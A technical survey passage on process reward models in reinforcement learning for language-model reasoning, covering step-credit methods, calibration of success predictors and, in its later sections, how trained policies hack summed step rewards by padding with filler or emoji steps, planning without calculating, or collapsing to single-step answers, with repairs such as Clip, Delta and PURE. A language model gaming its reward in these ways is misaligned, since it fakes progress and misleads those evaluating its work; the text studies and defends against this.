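Step rewards should help most where correct answers are rare. Zhou and colleagues collected 5,700 problems that the starting model had failed in all of 16 attempts, so GRPO had almost no correct answers to compare with wrong ones. After 20 updates, the model trained on PUM's rewards alone scored about 21 points higher than the one trained with GRPO, which needed about 5.4 times as many updates to come close to the same level.

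### Crediting the sound part of a failed attempt

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) describes *Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization* (VPPO), which uses a PRM only to find the first error, rather than relying on the size of its scores. A correct attempt earns 1, as usual. In a failed attempt, the tokens before the first wrong step get a credit of 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average credit per token.

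Suppose 40% of the attempts at the fraction problem are right, and the sound part makes up a third of each failed attempt. The average credit is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.50. In a failed attempt, the correct equation in step 1 gets 0.5 − 0.50 = 0, and the slip and everything after it get −0.50. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation would give every token in that attempt −0.40. If all the attempts fail, GRPO provides no signal, but VPPO gives the sound parts about +0.33 and the rest −0.17. On easy questions the average credit is higher than 0.5, so even the sound steps in failed attempts get a negative advantage. For more capable starting models, Liu and colleagues recommend raising these negative values to zero.

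VPPO's reward is a coarse version of the change in prediction. It penalises the point where the reasoning goes wrong, but gives every earlier step the same credit, whether or not the step made progress. It also departs from the shaping theorem because failed attempts keep some reward. A policy that always starts soundly but never solves the problem earns 0.5, more than one that solves 40% of its attempts and goes wrong at the first step in the rest.

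To show that the sound parts are worth saving, Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 failed attempts. In 88% of them, at least one step came before the first error, and on average the sound part covered 34% of the steps. They also had the model continue from the sound parts of failed attempts at 30 competition problems. On eight problems where the model had failed all 32 attempts, at least one continuation succeeded. This second result is weaker than it looks, because 32 continuations from each of 32 sound parts give the model 1,024 more attempts, and some of these might have succeeded even if they had started from the question alone.

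The training results are better evidence. The PRM was the seven-billion-parameter model the Qwen team trained with consensus filtering, and running it made each update take only about 1.1 times as long. The "mixed" method in the table adds the average of a PRM's step scores to the outcome reward for the whole attempt. The table shows average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

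| Starting model | GRPO | Mixed | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO's gains over GRPO are small but consistent across the three models. They depend on withholding credit from the last part of each sound prefix, a change made because the policy had begun splitting its reasoning into more and more steps. With 128 attempts per question on the AIME problems, the eight-billion-parameter model solved 59.9% of them at least once when trained with VPPO and 53.3% when trained with GRPO. The mixed method did worse than GRPO with all three starting models, so averaging a PRM's step scores into the reward can lower accuracy, even though using the PRM to locate the first error helped.

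## Whether predicted probabilities match actual success rates

Methods that subtract one prediction from another, or compare a prediction with a threshold, need accurate probabilities, whereas VPPO needs its PRM only to locate an error. A predictor is *calibrated* if its predictions match observed success rates. For example, the policy should go on to reach the correct answer 70% of the time from prefixes that the predictor scores at 0.7.

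### Measuring calibration

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each prediction p_i and its result y_i, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups similar predictions into bins. For each bin b it takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed success rate, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in the bin:

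$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

Suppose a predictor gives 0.9 to five prefixes, three of which lead to a correct answer, and 0.3 to five others, one of which does. The squared errors sum to 3(0.01) + 2(0.81) + 0.49 + 4(0.09) = 2.5, so the Brier score, their mean over the ten prefixes, is 0.25. The gap between predicted probability and success rate is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the first group and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 in the second. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.20. The table compares this predictor with two others on the same ten prefixes.

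| Predictor | First five | Other five | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Corrected | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

The constant predictor has a perfect ECE but gives every prefix the same probability, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence of a good predictor. The Brier score distinguishes it from the corrected predictor. However, even a perfect predictor has a Brier score above zero, because the outcomes are random.

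Correcting the overconfident predictor left its AUROC unchanged. A predictor can rank prefixes perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, if it reports the square root of each prefix's true success probability, it ranks the prefixes correctly but overestimates every probability between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of several finished solutions depends only on the ranking, so good results at that task are weak evidence of calibration.

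### What a wrong scale does in each use

Miscalibrated predictions do the least harm when used as a baseline. With λ = 1, they only add noise. With λ below 1, even a constant overestimate introduces bias, because the overestimate cancels between neighbouring tokens but not at the last one, where the actual outcome replaces the next prediction. With λ = 0, this lowers the estimated advantage of finishing the answer, relative to continuing, by the full overestimate, so training pushes the policy to write more.

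When the reward is the change in predicted probability from one step to the next, a constant error in the predictions cancels out, but a nonlinear error changes how credit is divided between steps. Suppose two steps raise the true success probability from 0.04 to 0.16 and then to 0.64, and the predictor reports the square roots, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The true gains are 0.12 and 0.48, but the rewards are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second step raises the probability four times as much as the first but gets only twice the reward. If the true probabilities are instead 0.01, 0.16 and 0.36, the gains are 0.15 and 0.20 but the rewards are 0.3 and 0.2, so the smaller gain earns the larger reward.

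The distortion doesn't change the order of alternative next steps from the same prefix, since they all start from the same prediction. It does change how training divides credit between the steps of an attempt and between easy and hard questions. A best-of-K prover deliberately distorts the scale in a similar way, to give more weight to progress on hard prefixes. The distortion from a miscalibrated predictor is a problem because it is unintended.

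A threshold turns a wrong probability directly into a wrong decision. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For C = 0.99, a success probability of 0.1 requires 44 attempts and one of 0.9 requires 2. If the predictor reports 0.9 when the truth is 0.1, the system stops after two attempts and has a 19% chance of a correct answer instead of 99%.

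### Correcting overconfident predictors

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared PRM scores with success rates measured from eight rollouts per prefix. The comparison used six solvers on the 500-problem MATH sample and the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The main PRM was the Qwen team's seven-billion-parameter model, trained with consensus filtering. Most of its errors were overestimates of the success rate.

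This is partly because consensus filtering makes a process reward model (PRM) better suited to judging whether steps are correct than to predicting success. On AIME, a weak solver can write several correct steps and still have almost no chance of solving the problem.

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues used *quantile regression*. They gave the PRM three outputs, which estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability, and fine-tuned a small number of its weights. For the percentile β, an output r and a measured success rate p̃, the loss is

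$$\beta\,\max(0,\tilde p-r)+(1-\beta)\,\max(0,r-\tilde p)$$

At β = 0.1, an overestimate adds nine times as much to the loss as an equally large underestimate. The loss is lowest when a tenth of the prefixes that the model cannot distinguish have success rates below r, so this output is a cautious estimate. The training data came from 500 other MATH questions, with eight solutions to each. The table shows the Brier score of the 50th-percentile prediction against the measured success rates, before and after the correction. Noise in the rollout counts adds at most 0.03 to each score.

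| Solver | MATH before | MATH after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the ECE fell from 0.51 to 0.07. But the large improvements on AIME are less impressive than they look. Llama-3.2-1B solves an AIME problem in only 0.4% of attempts, so always predicting zero would score about as well as the corrected PRM. The corrected PRM may have learned little more than that Llama-3.2-1B nearly always fails on hard problems.

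Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning did worse than fine-tuning the PRM, especially on AIME. Each of these simpler methods converts scores into probabilities by a fixed rule, so a score of 0.9 always becomes the same probability, even though success can be likely at that score on an easy problem and unlikely on a hard one. The fine-tuned PRM takes the question and the reasoning as input, so it can assign different probabilities in the two cases.

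Park and colleagues then used the formula for N to choose how many attempts to make at each question, up to 64, with the PRM picking the answer. The raw PRM scored the bare MATH questions so highly that nearly every question got a single attempt. This happened with all six solvers, though their accuracy with one attempt ranged from 23% to 80%. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy was 22.8% with the raw PRM, compared with 47.6% when every question got 64 attempts. With the corrected 10th percentile, it was 46.2%, using 41 attempts on average. Across the six solvers, the corrected version used 36% to 77% fewer attempts on MATH than the full 64 per question and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy. On AIME, it used 91% to 100% of the full budget.

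Quantile regression estimates each percentile separately, so the 90th can come out below the 50th. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid this with *conditional optimal transport*. Optimal transport maps one distribution to another while minimizing the average squared distance that values move. For single numbers, this map preserves order, so a higher percentile always gets a success probability at least as high. Ma and colleagues train a network to produce such a map for each prefix from the PRM's hidden state, and it can then give any percentile without retraining.

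They tested three PRMs with the same solvers and benchmarks. Averaged over the six solvers, the Brier scores were:

| PRM | Benchmark | Uncorrected | Quantile regression | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | MATH | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Qwen | AIME | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ReasonEval | MATH | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ReasonEval | AIME | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Math-Shepherd | MATH | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
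| Math-Shepherd | AIME | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Both corrections made Math-Shepherd's predictions on AIME worse. Ma and colleagues fitted the corrections on MATH problems, and the fit did not carry over to AIME. They add that a correction depends on the PRM's ranking quality, so it can't make an unreliable PRM reliable.

Optimal transport's lead over quantile regression is harder to judge. Ma and colleagues implemented quantile regression as a single linear layer on fixed hidden states, whereas Park and colleagues also adjusted weights inside the PRM. Ma and colleagues also scored the median for quantile regression but the mean for optimal transport, and the mean minimises squared error. Their MATH figures include the questions they used to fit the corrections. The two papers' numbers aren't comparable either, since the uncorrected Qwen PRM averages 0.58 on AIME in Ma and colleagues' paper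 and 0.31 in Park and colleagues' paper.

Knowing the whole distribution of a question's success probability helps in choosing the number of attempts. If the probability is known to be 0.5, three attempts include a correct one 87.5% of the time. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one correct attempt drops to 63.5%. Ma and colleagues average over the distribution, so a question with an uncertain success probability gets more attempts than it would from a single estimate.

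### How calibration drifts

The probability of success depends on the solver as well as the prefix, so a calibrated predictor can become miscalibrated when the solver is replaced. The raw Qwen PRM gave six very different solvers the same score on the same question, so it could not have been right for all of them. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains more generally that a value model fitted on plentiful data from one policy can be informative about another but have the wrong scale. It proposes keeping the model and refitting only the scale on a smaller sample. Another option is to give the critic information about the solver, as GenAC does.

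The other cause is training. As the policy improves, it succeeds from prefixes where it used to fail, so a frozen predictor starts to underestimate its success rate. A group average avoids this problem because it is calculated from the current policy's attempts.

There is little direct evidence on how fast this happens. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model that judges answers stayed well calibrated through 100 reinforcement learning steps and 25,600 samples, with its average reward remaining 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. That is encouraging, but the judge scored finished answers rather than prefixes. Whether a finished answer is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so the judge only had to handle new kinds of answers. For a prefix predictor, the correct value for the same text also changes as the policy changes.

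*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) measured how well a frozen verifier's rankings agreed with an outside panel's while an image generator trained. The rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Updating the verifier every 2,000 steps on labels it had produced itself brought the correlation back to 0.50 after the first update, but only to 0.19 after the fourth. The study measured ranking of images, not calibration on reasoning, but its results are a reason to avoid refitting a predictor on its own judgements. Mathematical training runs can refit on checked answers instead.

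*C-GRPO* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on the error that policy drift causes in a method that periodically recalibrates its thresholds. The expected error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps since the last recalibration, so recalibrating a quarter as often would at most double the limit and would cut the extra work to a quarter. The result assumes that the policy changes smoothly and that training penalizes moving away from a reference model. It describes how the error grows in the worst case and is not a measured rate. How quickly a prefix predictor loses its calibration in an ordinary training run remains largely unmeasured.

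### Sampling more where the outcome is uncertain

A predictor can also help GRPO avoid groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong, as V₀ does when it decides how many attempts to give each question. *TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to prefixes as well as questions. Its policies are agents that work in turns, each with a thought, an action such as a web search or a Python calculation, and the action's result. A predictor with 0.6 billion parameters estimates the success probability v for the question and again after each turn.

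TRACE first divides the attempts among the questions. With m attempts, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is

$$1-v^m-(1-v)^m$$

The chance that four attempts include both a success and a failure is 0.875 when the success probability v is 0.5 but only 0.19 when v is 0.05, so most of the budget goes to questions of medium difficulty. TRACE then adds new continuations from prefixes of these attempts, choosing prefixes where a new continuation is likely to end differently from the original. If the original attempt failed, the chance that at least one of k continuations succeeds is 1 − (1 − v)^k, where v is now the success probability from that prefix. If the original succeeded, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − v^k. The best prefixes are therefore those where the original result was unlikely, such as a failure when v was high.

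There is also likely more to learn from uncertain prefixes. Zou and colleagues prove that if an attempt's true success probability is currently V, the squared changes in that probability over the rest of the attempt add up to V(1 − V) on average. This total is 0.25 at V = 0.5 and about 0.05 at V = 0.95, so an attempt that is already nearly certain to succeed has few important steps left.

The table shows average accuracy on each type of task for an eight-billion-parameter policy. The version with random branching also adds continuations from prefixes but doesn't use a predictor to choose them. All three methods had about the same sampling budget.

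| Task | GRPO | Random branching | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70.0 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| Questions needing several searches | 48.5 | 49.5 | 50.6 |
| Function calling | 43.5 | 44.2 | 46.2 |

On mathematics, the share of questions with both successes and failures rose from 26.8% under GRPO to 60.6%, but accuracy rose by only about one point. The policy's learning evidently doesn't increase in proportion to the number of informative questions. On the search task, the predictor took up only 3.2% of the training time with the eight-billion-parameter policy and 2.3% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

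Zou and colleagues report how well the predictor ranks questions and prefixes, and argue that ranking matters more than calibration, but their own formulas suggest otherwise. For example, if two questions have true success probabilities of 0.25 and 0.64, two attempts will produce one success and one failure 37.5% of the time on the first question and 46% on the second, so the second should get more of the budget. A predictor that reports the square roots, 0.5 and 0.8, ranks the questions correctly but puts the chances of a mixed result at 50% and 32%, so the first question gets the attempts instead. Overconfidence also wastes continuations. If an attempt fails from a prefix with a true success probability of 0.1 and a predicted one of 0.9, TRACE computes a 90% chance that a new continuation will succeed, when the real chance is 10%.

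Retraining probably limits this damage. TRACE updates the predictor after every round of sampling, using the success rates from that round, so the predictor keeps up with the policy as it improves. However, only 6% of the examples in each update are prefixes of attempts, and the rest are questions alone. The predictor could therefore be less well calibrated on prefixes than on questions.

### Rejecting weak attempts early

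A prediction can also save compute by ending attempts that look likely to fail. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to beam search. Ordinarily, the model writes a whole step for each candidate before the PRM scores it. Here, the PRM scores each candidate after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the step, and only the best quarter continue. The paper reports using 1.4 to 9 times less compute with no loss of accuracy.

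The detailed results are more mixed. The table shows accuracy on the 500-problem MATH sample for two 3-billion-parameter models, with compute relative to ordinary beam search in brackets.

| PRM scores the step | Llama, 4 candidates | Llama, 64 candidates | Qwen, 4 candidates | Qwen, 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its end | 46.2 (100%) | 51.4 (100%) | 51.7 (100%) | 58.8 (100%) |
| After 32 tokens | 39.6 (33%) | 47.2 (94%) | 45.9 (17%) | 55.6 (66%) |
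| After 64 tokens | 42.0 (30%) | 51.2 (91%) | 53.9 (15%) | 59.3 (49%) |
| After 128 tokens | 45.5 (12%) | 51.3 (69%) | 55.2 (11%) | 66.1 (36%) |

Scoring after 32 tokens lowered accuracy in every column, by 3 to 7 points. After 128 tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by less than a point and Qwen's rose. The seven-point gain with 64 candidates is odd, because the early score is based on less text than the end-of-step score. The compute figures are also odd, because waiting longer should use more compute when every candidate writes more before the rejection and the same number survive. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that the survivors are better and so waste less compute later, which might explain part of the discrepancy.

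The evidence for the early scores is also indirect. Their correlation with the PRM's score at the end of the step is 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. This measures how well the PRM anticipates itself, not whether it keeps the attempts that lead to correct answers. A theorem in the paper limits the chance of rejecting the best of N candidates to

$$(N-1)\,e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}$$

where Δ is the smallest gap between the expected early score of the best candidate and that of any other, and σ is the size of the noise. With four candidates and a gap of four times the noise, the limit is 5.5%. With 64 candidates and the same gap it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

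Miscalibration does no harm when the system keeps the best quarter of attempts, because that depends only on the ranking. It does matter when the system rejects every attempt below a fixed probability, although choosing the threshold on data from the same policy can make up for a wrong scale. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, chose their threshold this way for a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. A separate predictor flagged 86.4% of the reasoning that another model had judged incorrect and 10.3% of the reasoning it had judged correct. Discarding everything flagged would remove 29% of the attempts, including about one in ten of the correct ones, and raise the share of correct attempts among the rest from 76% to 95%.

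Karnik and colleagues steered the flagged reasoning, rather than discarding it, by making tokens with higher predicted success more likely. This corrected 76.1% of the incorrect attempts and made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect.

Early rejection causes a further problem in reinforcement learning, because the rejected attempts are part of the training data. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts would succeed, and the system rejects 50, including 4 that would have succeeded. Then 36 of the remaining 50 succeed, which raises the group average from 0.40 to 0.72 and removes most of the failures the policy could have learned from. Counting the rejected attempts as failures restores the group's size but penalises the four that would have succeeded. Cheshmi and colleagues tested rejection only on models that were no longer being trained, and left its use in reinforcement learning as an open question.

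## Exploits that come from adding up step rewards

Adding up step scores rewards padding, and a policy can exploit this even when the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

### The arithmetic of padding

In the failed fraction attempt, the success probability is 0.60 after step 1, 0.10 after the slip and 0 at the end. Suppose the policy inserts ten filler steps after step 1, such as "Let us now proceed carefully." These steps don't change the chance of success, so a perfect predictor gives each of them 0.60 as well. The table also includes a correct solution, with success probabilities of 0.60, 0.95 and 1.

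| How the step scores are combined | Failed attempt | Failed attempt with ten filler steps | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.70 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Average score | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Sum of changes | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.60 |

The filler adds 6.0 to the sum of scores and nothing to the sum of changes. If a correct answer earns an extra 1, the correct solution gets 3.55 in total, far less than the padded failure. A padded correct solution would get more than either, so the sum doesn't favour wrong answers in themselves. But ten filler steps add more reward than solving the problem does, and they are much easier to learn.

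Averaging the scores keeps the total below 1, but the filler still more than doubles the failed attempt's average.

### Padding in a training run

In October 2024, Gao, Xu and colleagues reported a training run in which this happened, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH. A correct answer earned 5, and each step also earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1. At those weights, nine filler steps scoring 0.60 each add up to 5.4, more than a correct answer earns. The PRM was trained with Math-Shepherd's method, using hard labels from eight rollouts per step.

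During training, the answers grew longer and had more steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. One printed answer, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, starts with the step "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98. Steps near the end include "ready", scored at 0.12, and "nothing", scored at 0.13. The total was 146.42, so the answer must have had more than 140 steps. The PRM correctly gave the last steps low scores, but they still raised the total. Because scores can't be negative, an extra step never lowers the total.

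The table gives accuracy on MATH. The policy trained for five passes through the data, but if accuracy collapsed, Gao and colleagues report the result from an earlier pass.

| Added to the outcome reward | Greedy answers (%) | Sampled answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Nothing | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Learned score for the whole answer | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| PRM scores, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
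| Normalised PRM scores, after two passes | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Normalised PRM scores, after five passes | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| PRM scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| PRM scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| PRM scores with Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

After one pass, the model trained with plain PRM scores was worse than before training. Normalising the scores, as DeepSeekMath did, only delayed the collapse.

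The learned whole-answer score came from a model trained to predict whether the answer is correct. Adding it to the outcome reward left accuracy within a tenth of a point of the outcome reward alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that the score contains no information beyond the true outcome, which training already has. Uesato and colleagues did benefit from such a model, but they used it to choose which attempts the language model should imitate.

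Two common remedies for long answers also failed in a test on altered solutions. Gao and colleagues added nonsense steps to a solution, repeated a middle step, or repeated the last sentence, and compared the total rewards. With a fixed penalty per step, the padded versions could still score higher than the original in all three cases. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed only when they repeated the last sentence enough times.

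### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score r_k and removes anything above zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

No step can now earn a positive reward, so adding steps never raises the total. With η = 0.5, the three steps of the failed attempt earn 0, −0.40 and −0.50, and the ten filler steps earn 0. Filler that scores below the threshold lowers the total.

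The drawback is that all steps above the threshold get the same reward. A step that raises the success probability from 0.60 to 0.95 gets no more than a step that restates earlier work. Every step below the threshold lowers the total reward, even if it makes progress. On a hard problem, the success probability of a sound solution may stay below 0.5 until the last few steps. A reward based on that probability would penalise most of the solution, and the policy could lose less by giving up early. Hard labels reduce this problem because they push the scores of most workable prefixes towards 1.

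*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution of K steps, the rewards are

$$r'_k = r_k - r_{k+1}\ \ (k < K-1), \qquad r'_{K-1} = r_{K-1}, \qquad r'_K = 0$$

The subtraction here takes the next step's score from the current one, whereas the change in prediction takes the previous score from the current one. In the failed attempt, the rewards are 0.50, 0.10 and 0, so step 1 earns most of its reward because the next step is bad. That effect disappears when PPO also credits each step with the rewards that follow it, because the later scores cancel in the sum. Step k is left with its own score r_k plus the outcome reward. Step 1 therefore gets 0.60, the slip 0.10 and each filler step 0.60, however many steps follow. The last step gets only the outcome reward.

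How well this works depends on what the PRM measures. If it predicts success, a filler step scores the same as the prefix before it, so after a good critic subtracts that score, the filler has an advantage of zero. If the PRM instead scores the correctness of each step, it might give a harmless restatement 0.98, while attempts at the difficult step average 0.70 because some are wrong. Delta still favours the restatement at that point. The policy can no longer build up reward by adding steps, but it may learn to put off the difficult one.

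Both repairs stopped the collapse, but the gain over the outcome reward was small. The best greedy result was only 0.86 points above the outcome reward alone, and an accuracy near 30% on 5,000 test problems has a standard error of about 0.65 points. Gao and colleagues also trained five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using Clip and Delta together. Over all six models, the average gain on MATH was about 0.4 points for greedy answers and 1.2 points for sampled ones.

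### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, blame the addition itself. When people use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often take the lowest step score as the score of the whole. Cheng and colleagues train the policy on the same quantity, in a method called PURE. If w is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step t is

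$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

Their PRM learned from the human step labels in PRM800K and can give wrong steps negative scores. Suppose it scores the three steps of the fraction attempt at +0.9, −0.8 and −0.3, and each filler step at +0.9.

| Step | Sum of later scores | Sum, with ten filler steps | Worst later score, with or without filler |
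|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (correct equation) | −0.2 | +8.8 | −0.8 |
| Step 2 (the 7 not doubled) | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Step 3 (wrong answer) | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

In practice, PURE leaves the training code's addition in place and changes the scores that go into it:

$$r^*_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The lowest score gets the most weight. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues use, the slip's score only changes from −0.80 to −0.79, while the other steps' scores shrink to almost zero. A higher T makes padding effective again. At T = 1, the transformed scores of the failed attempt add up to −0.46, but adding ten filler steps raises the total to +0.23.

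Cheng and colleagues tested settings of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on Qwen2.5-7B. The 0.1 setting did best, with an average of 45.6% against 42.8% for the other two. However, all five of its benchmark scores also appear in the paper's main results under a different training set-up, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed PRM scores collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. The cause was a different exploit from Gao's padding. The PRM gave high scores to steps that planned the solution and negative scores to wrong calculations, so the model learned to plan without calculating. One printed answer to a trigonometry problem has seven steps that each describe what to do next, but none calculates a value.

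With the worst-step credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks for each run's best checkpoint. The runs in the last column used the PRM on every problem and the answer check on a tenth of them.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer check only | PURE, PRM only | PURE, PRM and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
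| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many steps as the answer-check run to reach the same accuracy on the 500-problem MATH sample. The five-point lead in the middle row is less secure, because it shrinks to 0.6 points without AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The best-checkpoint results also don't show that the PRM-only run later collapsed too, at step 270, this time into nearly empty answers.

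The worst-step rule loses much of the information that makes step rewards useful. Step 1 is correct but gets the same −0.8 as the slip, and an outcome reward would also treat the two steps alike. Progress adds no reward unless it raises the lowest score. A single misjudged step can also determine the value of a whole solution, and this risk grows with length. If the PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of sound steps, independently, a sound solution of 50 steps has a 64% chance of containing at least one such error. The rule therefore tends to favour solutions with fewer steps.

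Using the lowest step score also suits some PRMs better than others. If the scores are success probabilities, the lowest score in a failed attempt is usually the last, because by then the answer is certain to be wrong. Every step then gets the same credit, and the lowest score identifies only the last step.

### Averages and baselines that depend on the number of steps

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on medical multiple-choice questions without using the correct answers. Each attempt received a single reward, either the lowest or the average of the step scores from a medical PRM. With the lowest score, mean accuracy across four datasets rose from 63.5% to 74.0%. With the average score, the reward climbed almost to its maximum while accuracy fell. Attempts with no readable answer earned zero.

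Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, also saw policies inflate the number of steps under an averaged reward. Their PRM judged each step in writing, then gave a verdict on the whole solution. The reward was 0.4 times the share of steps judged correct, plus 0.6 if the verdict was favourable. For the fraction attempt, with one correct step out of three and an unfavourable verdict, adding ten correct but useless steps would raise the reward from 0.13 to 0.34.

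Another of their schemes had the opposite effect, and the policy collapsed to single-step solutions. Their best reported average, 47.4% over six benchmarks, came from using only the verdict as the reward, while training on the true answers gave 43.9%. A learned score for the whole solution can therefore help when it replaces the answer check and comes from a larger model, even though Gao and colleagues gained nothing by adding such a score to the check.

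Cheng and colleagues also got single-step answers, and traced them to their baseline, which subtracted the other attempts' average reward per step from every step. Each step's credit includes all later rewards, so a step with ten steps after it had the baseline subtracted eleven times. When the average is positive, solutions with more steps lose more. The policy stopped writing the double line breaks that separated steps and put the whole solution into one block. The proof that a baseline does no harm fails here because the amount subtracted depends on how many steps the policy writes afterwards. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline spread over tokens and scaled by the maximum answer length.

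These exploits are possible because the policy writes the markers that divide its reasoning into steps. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of VPPO, which identifies a step by the literal word "Step" and a number. Cutting attempts into fixed-length segments, as P2S does, would stop the policy from choosing where to divide its reasoning, though a segment might then begin or end mid-argument.

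### Taking back the extra reward

The repairs described so far limit the total reward from the steps, but none guarantees that the best policy stays the same. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two corrections meant to guarantee this, as the shaping theorem does for step rewards that equal the change in a score.

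One is *generalized reward matching* (GRM), which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) developed in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* for agents that earn bonuses for exploring. The agent receives each bonus, but the correction subtracts it later in the same episode. A bonus subtracted immediately has no effect. Forbes and colleagues therefore often wait until the last step, so that the agent doesn't quickly learn that the bonuses cancel out.

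For language models, the 2026 paper simply subtracts the episode's mean step reward F̄ from each step reward F_t. Over the T steps of any attempt, the corrected rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(F_t-\bar F\right)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_t-T\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_t=0$$

The failed attempt has a mean of 0.23, so its steps get corrected rewards of +0.37, −0.13 and −0.23. With ten filler steps the mean is 0.52, and the corrected rewards again add up to zero. Since every attempt gets zero in total, only the outcome reward can distinguish between attempts.

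The guarantee severely limits the PRM's usefulness. If GRPO gives every token the attempt's total reward, the corrected PRM scores contribute nothing. They can affect learning only if the algorithm treats steps differently, but then the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onward. Padding then still increases the reward after step 1. The rest of the failed attempt earns −0.37 without filler and −0.08 with it, because filler raises the mean that the correction subtracts from the later, worse steps.

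The original GRM did not have this problem because it never took back a reward before giving it. Using the mean does this, because the mean includes the scores of steps that the policy hasn't yet written. But with no discounting and full credit for later rewards, the original GRM has little benefit either. If it takes back all the bonuses at the end, the bonuses and deductions still to come at any step add up to minus the bonuses already received. The policy can no longer change that amount, so it acts as a baseline, and the bonuses disappear from the expected gradient.

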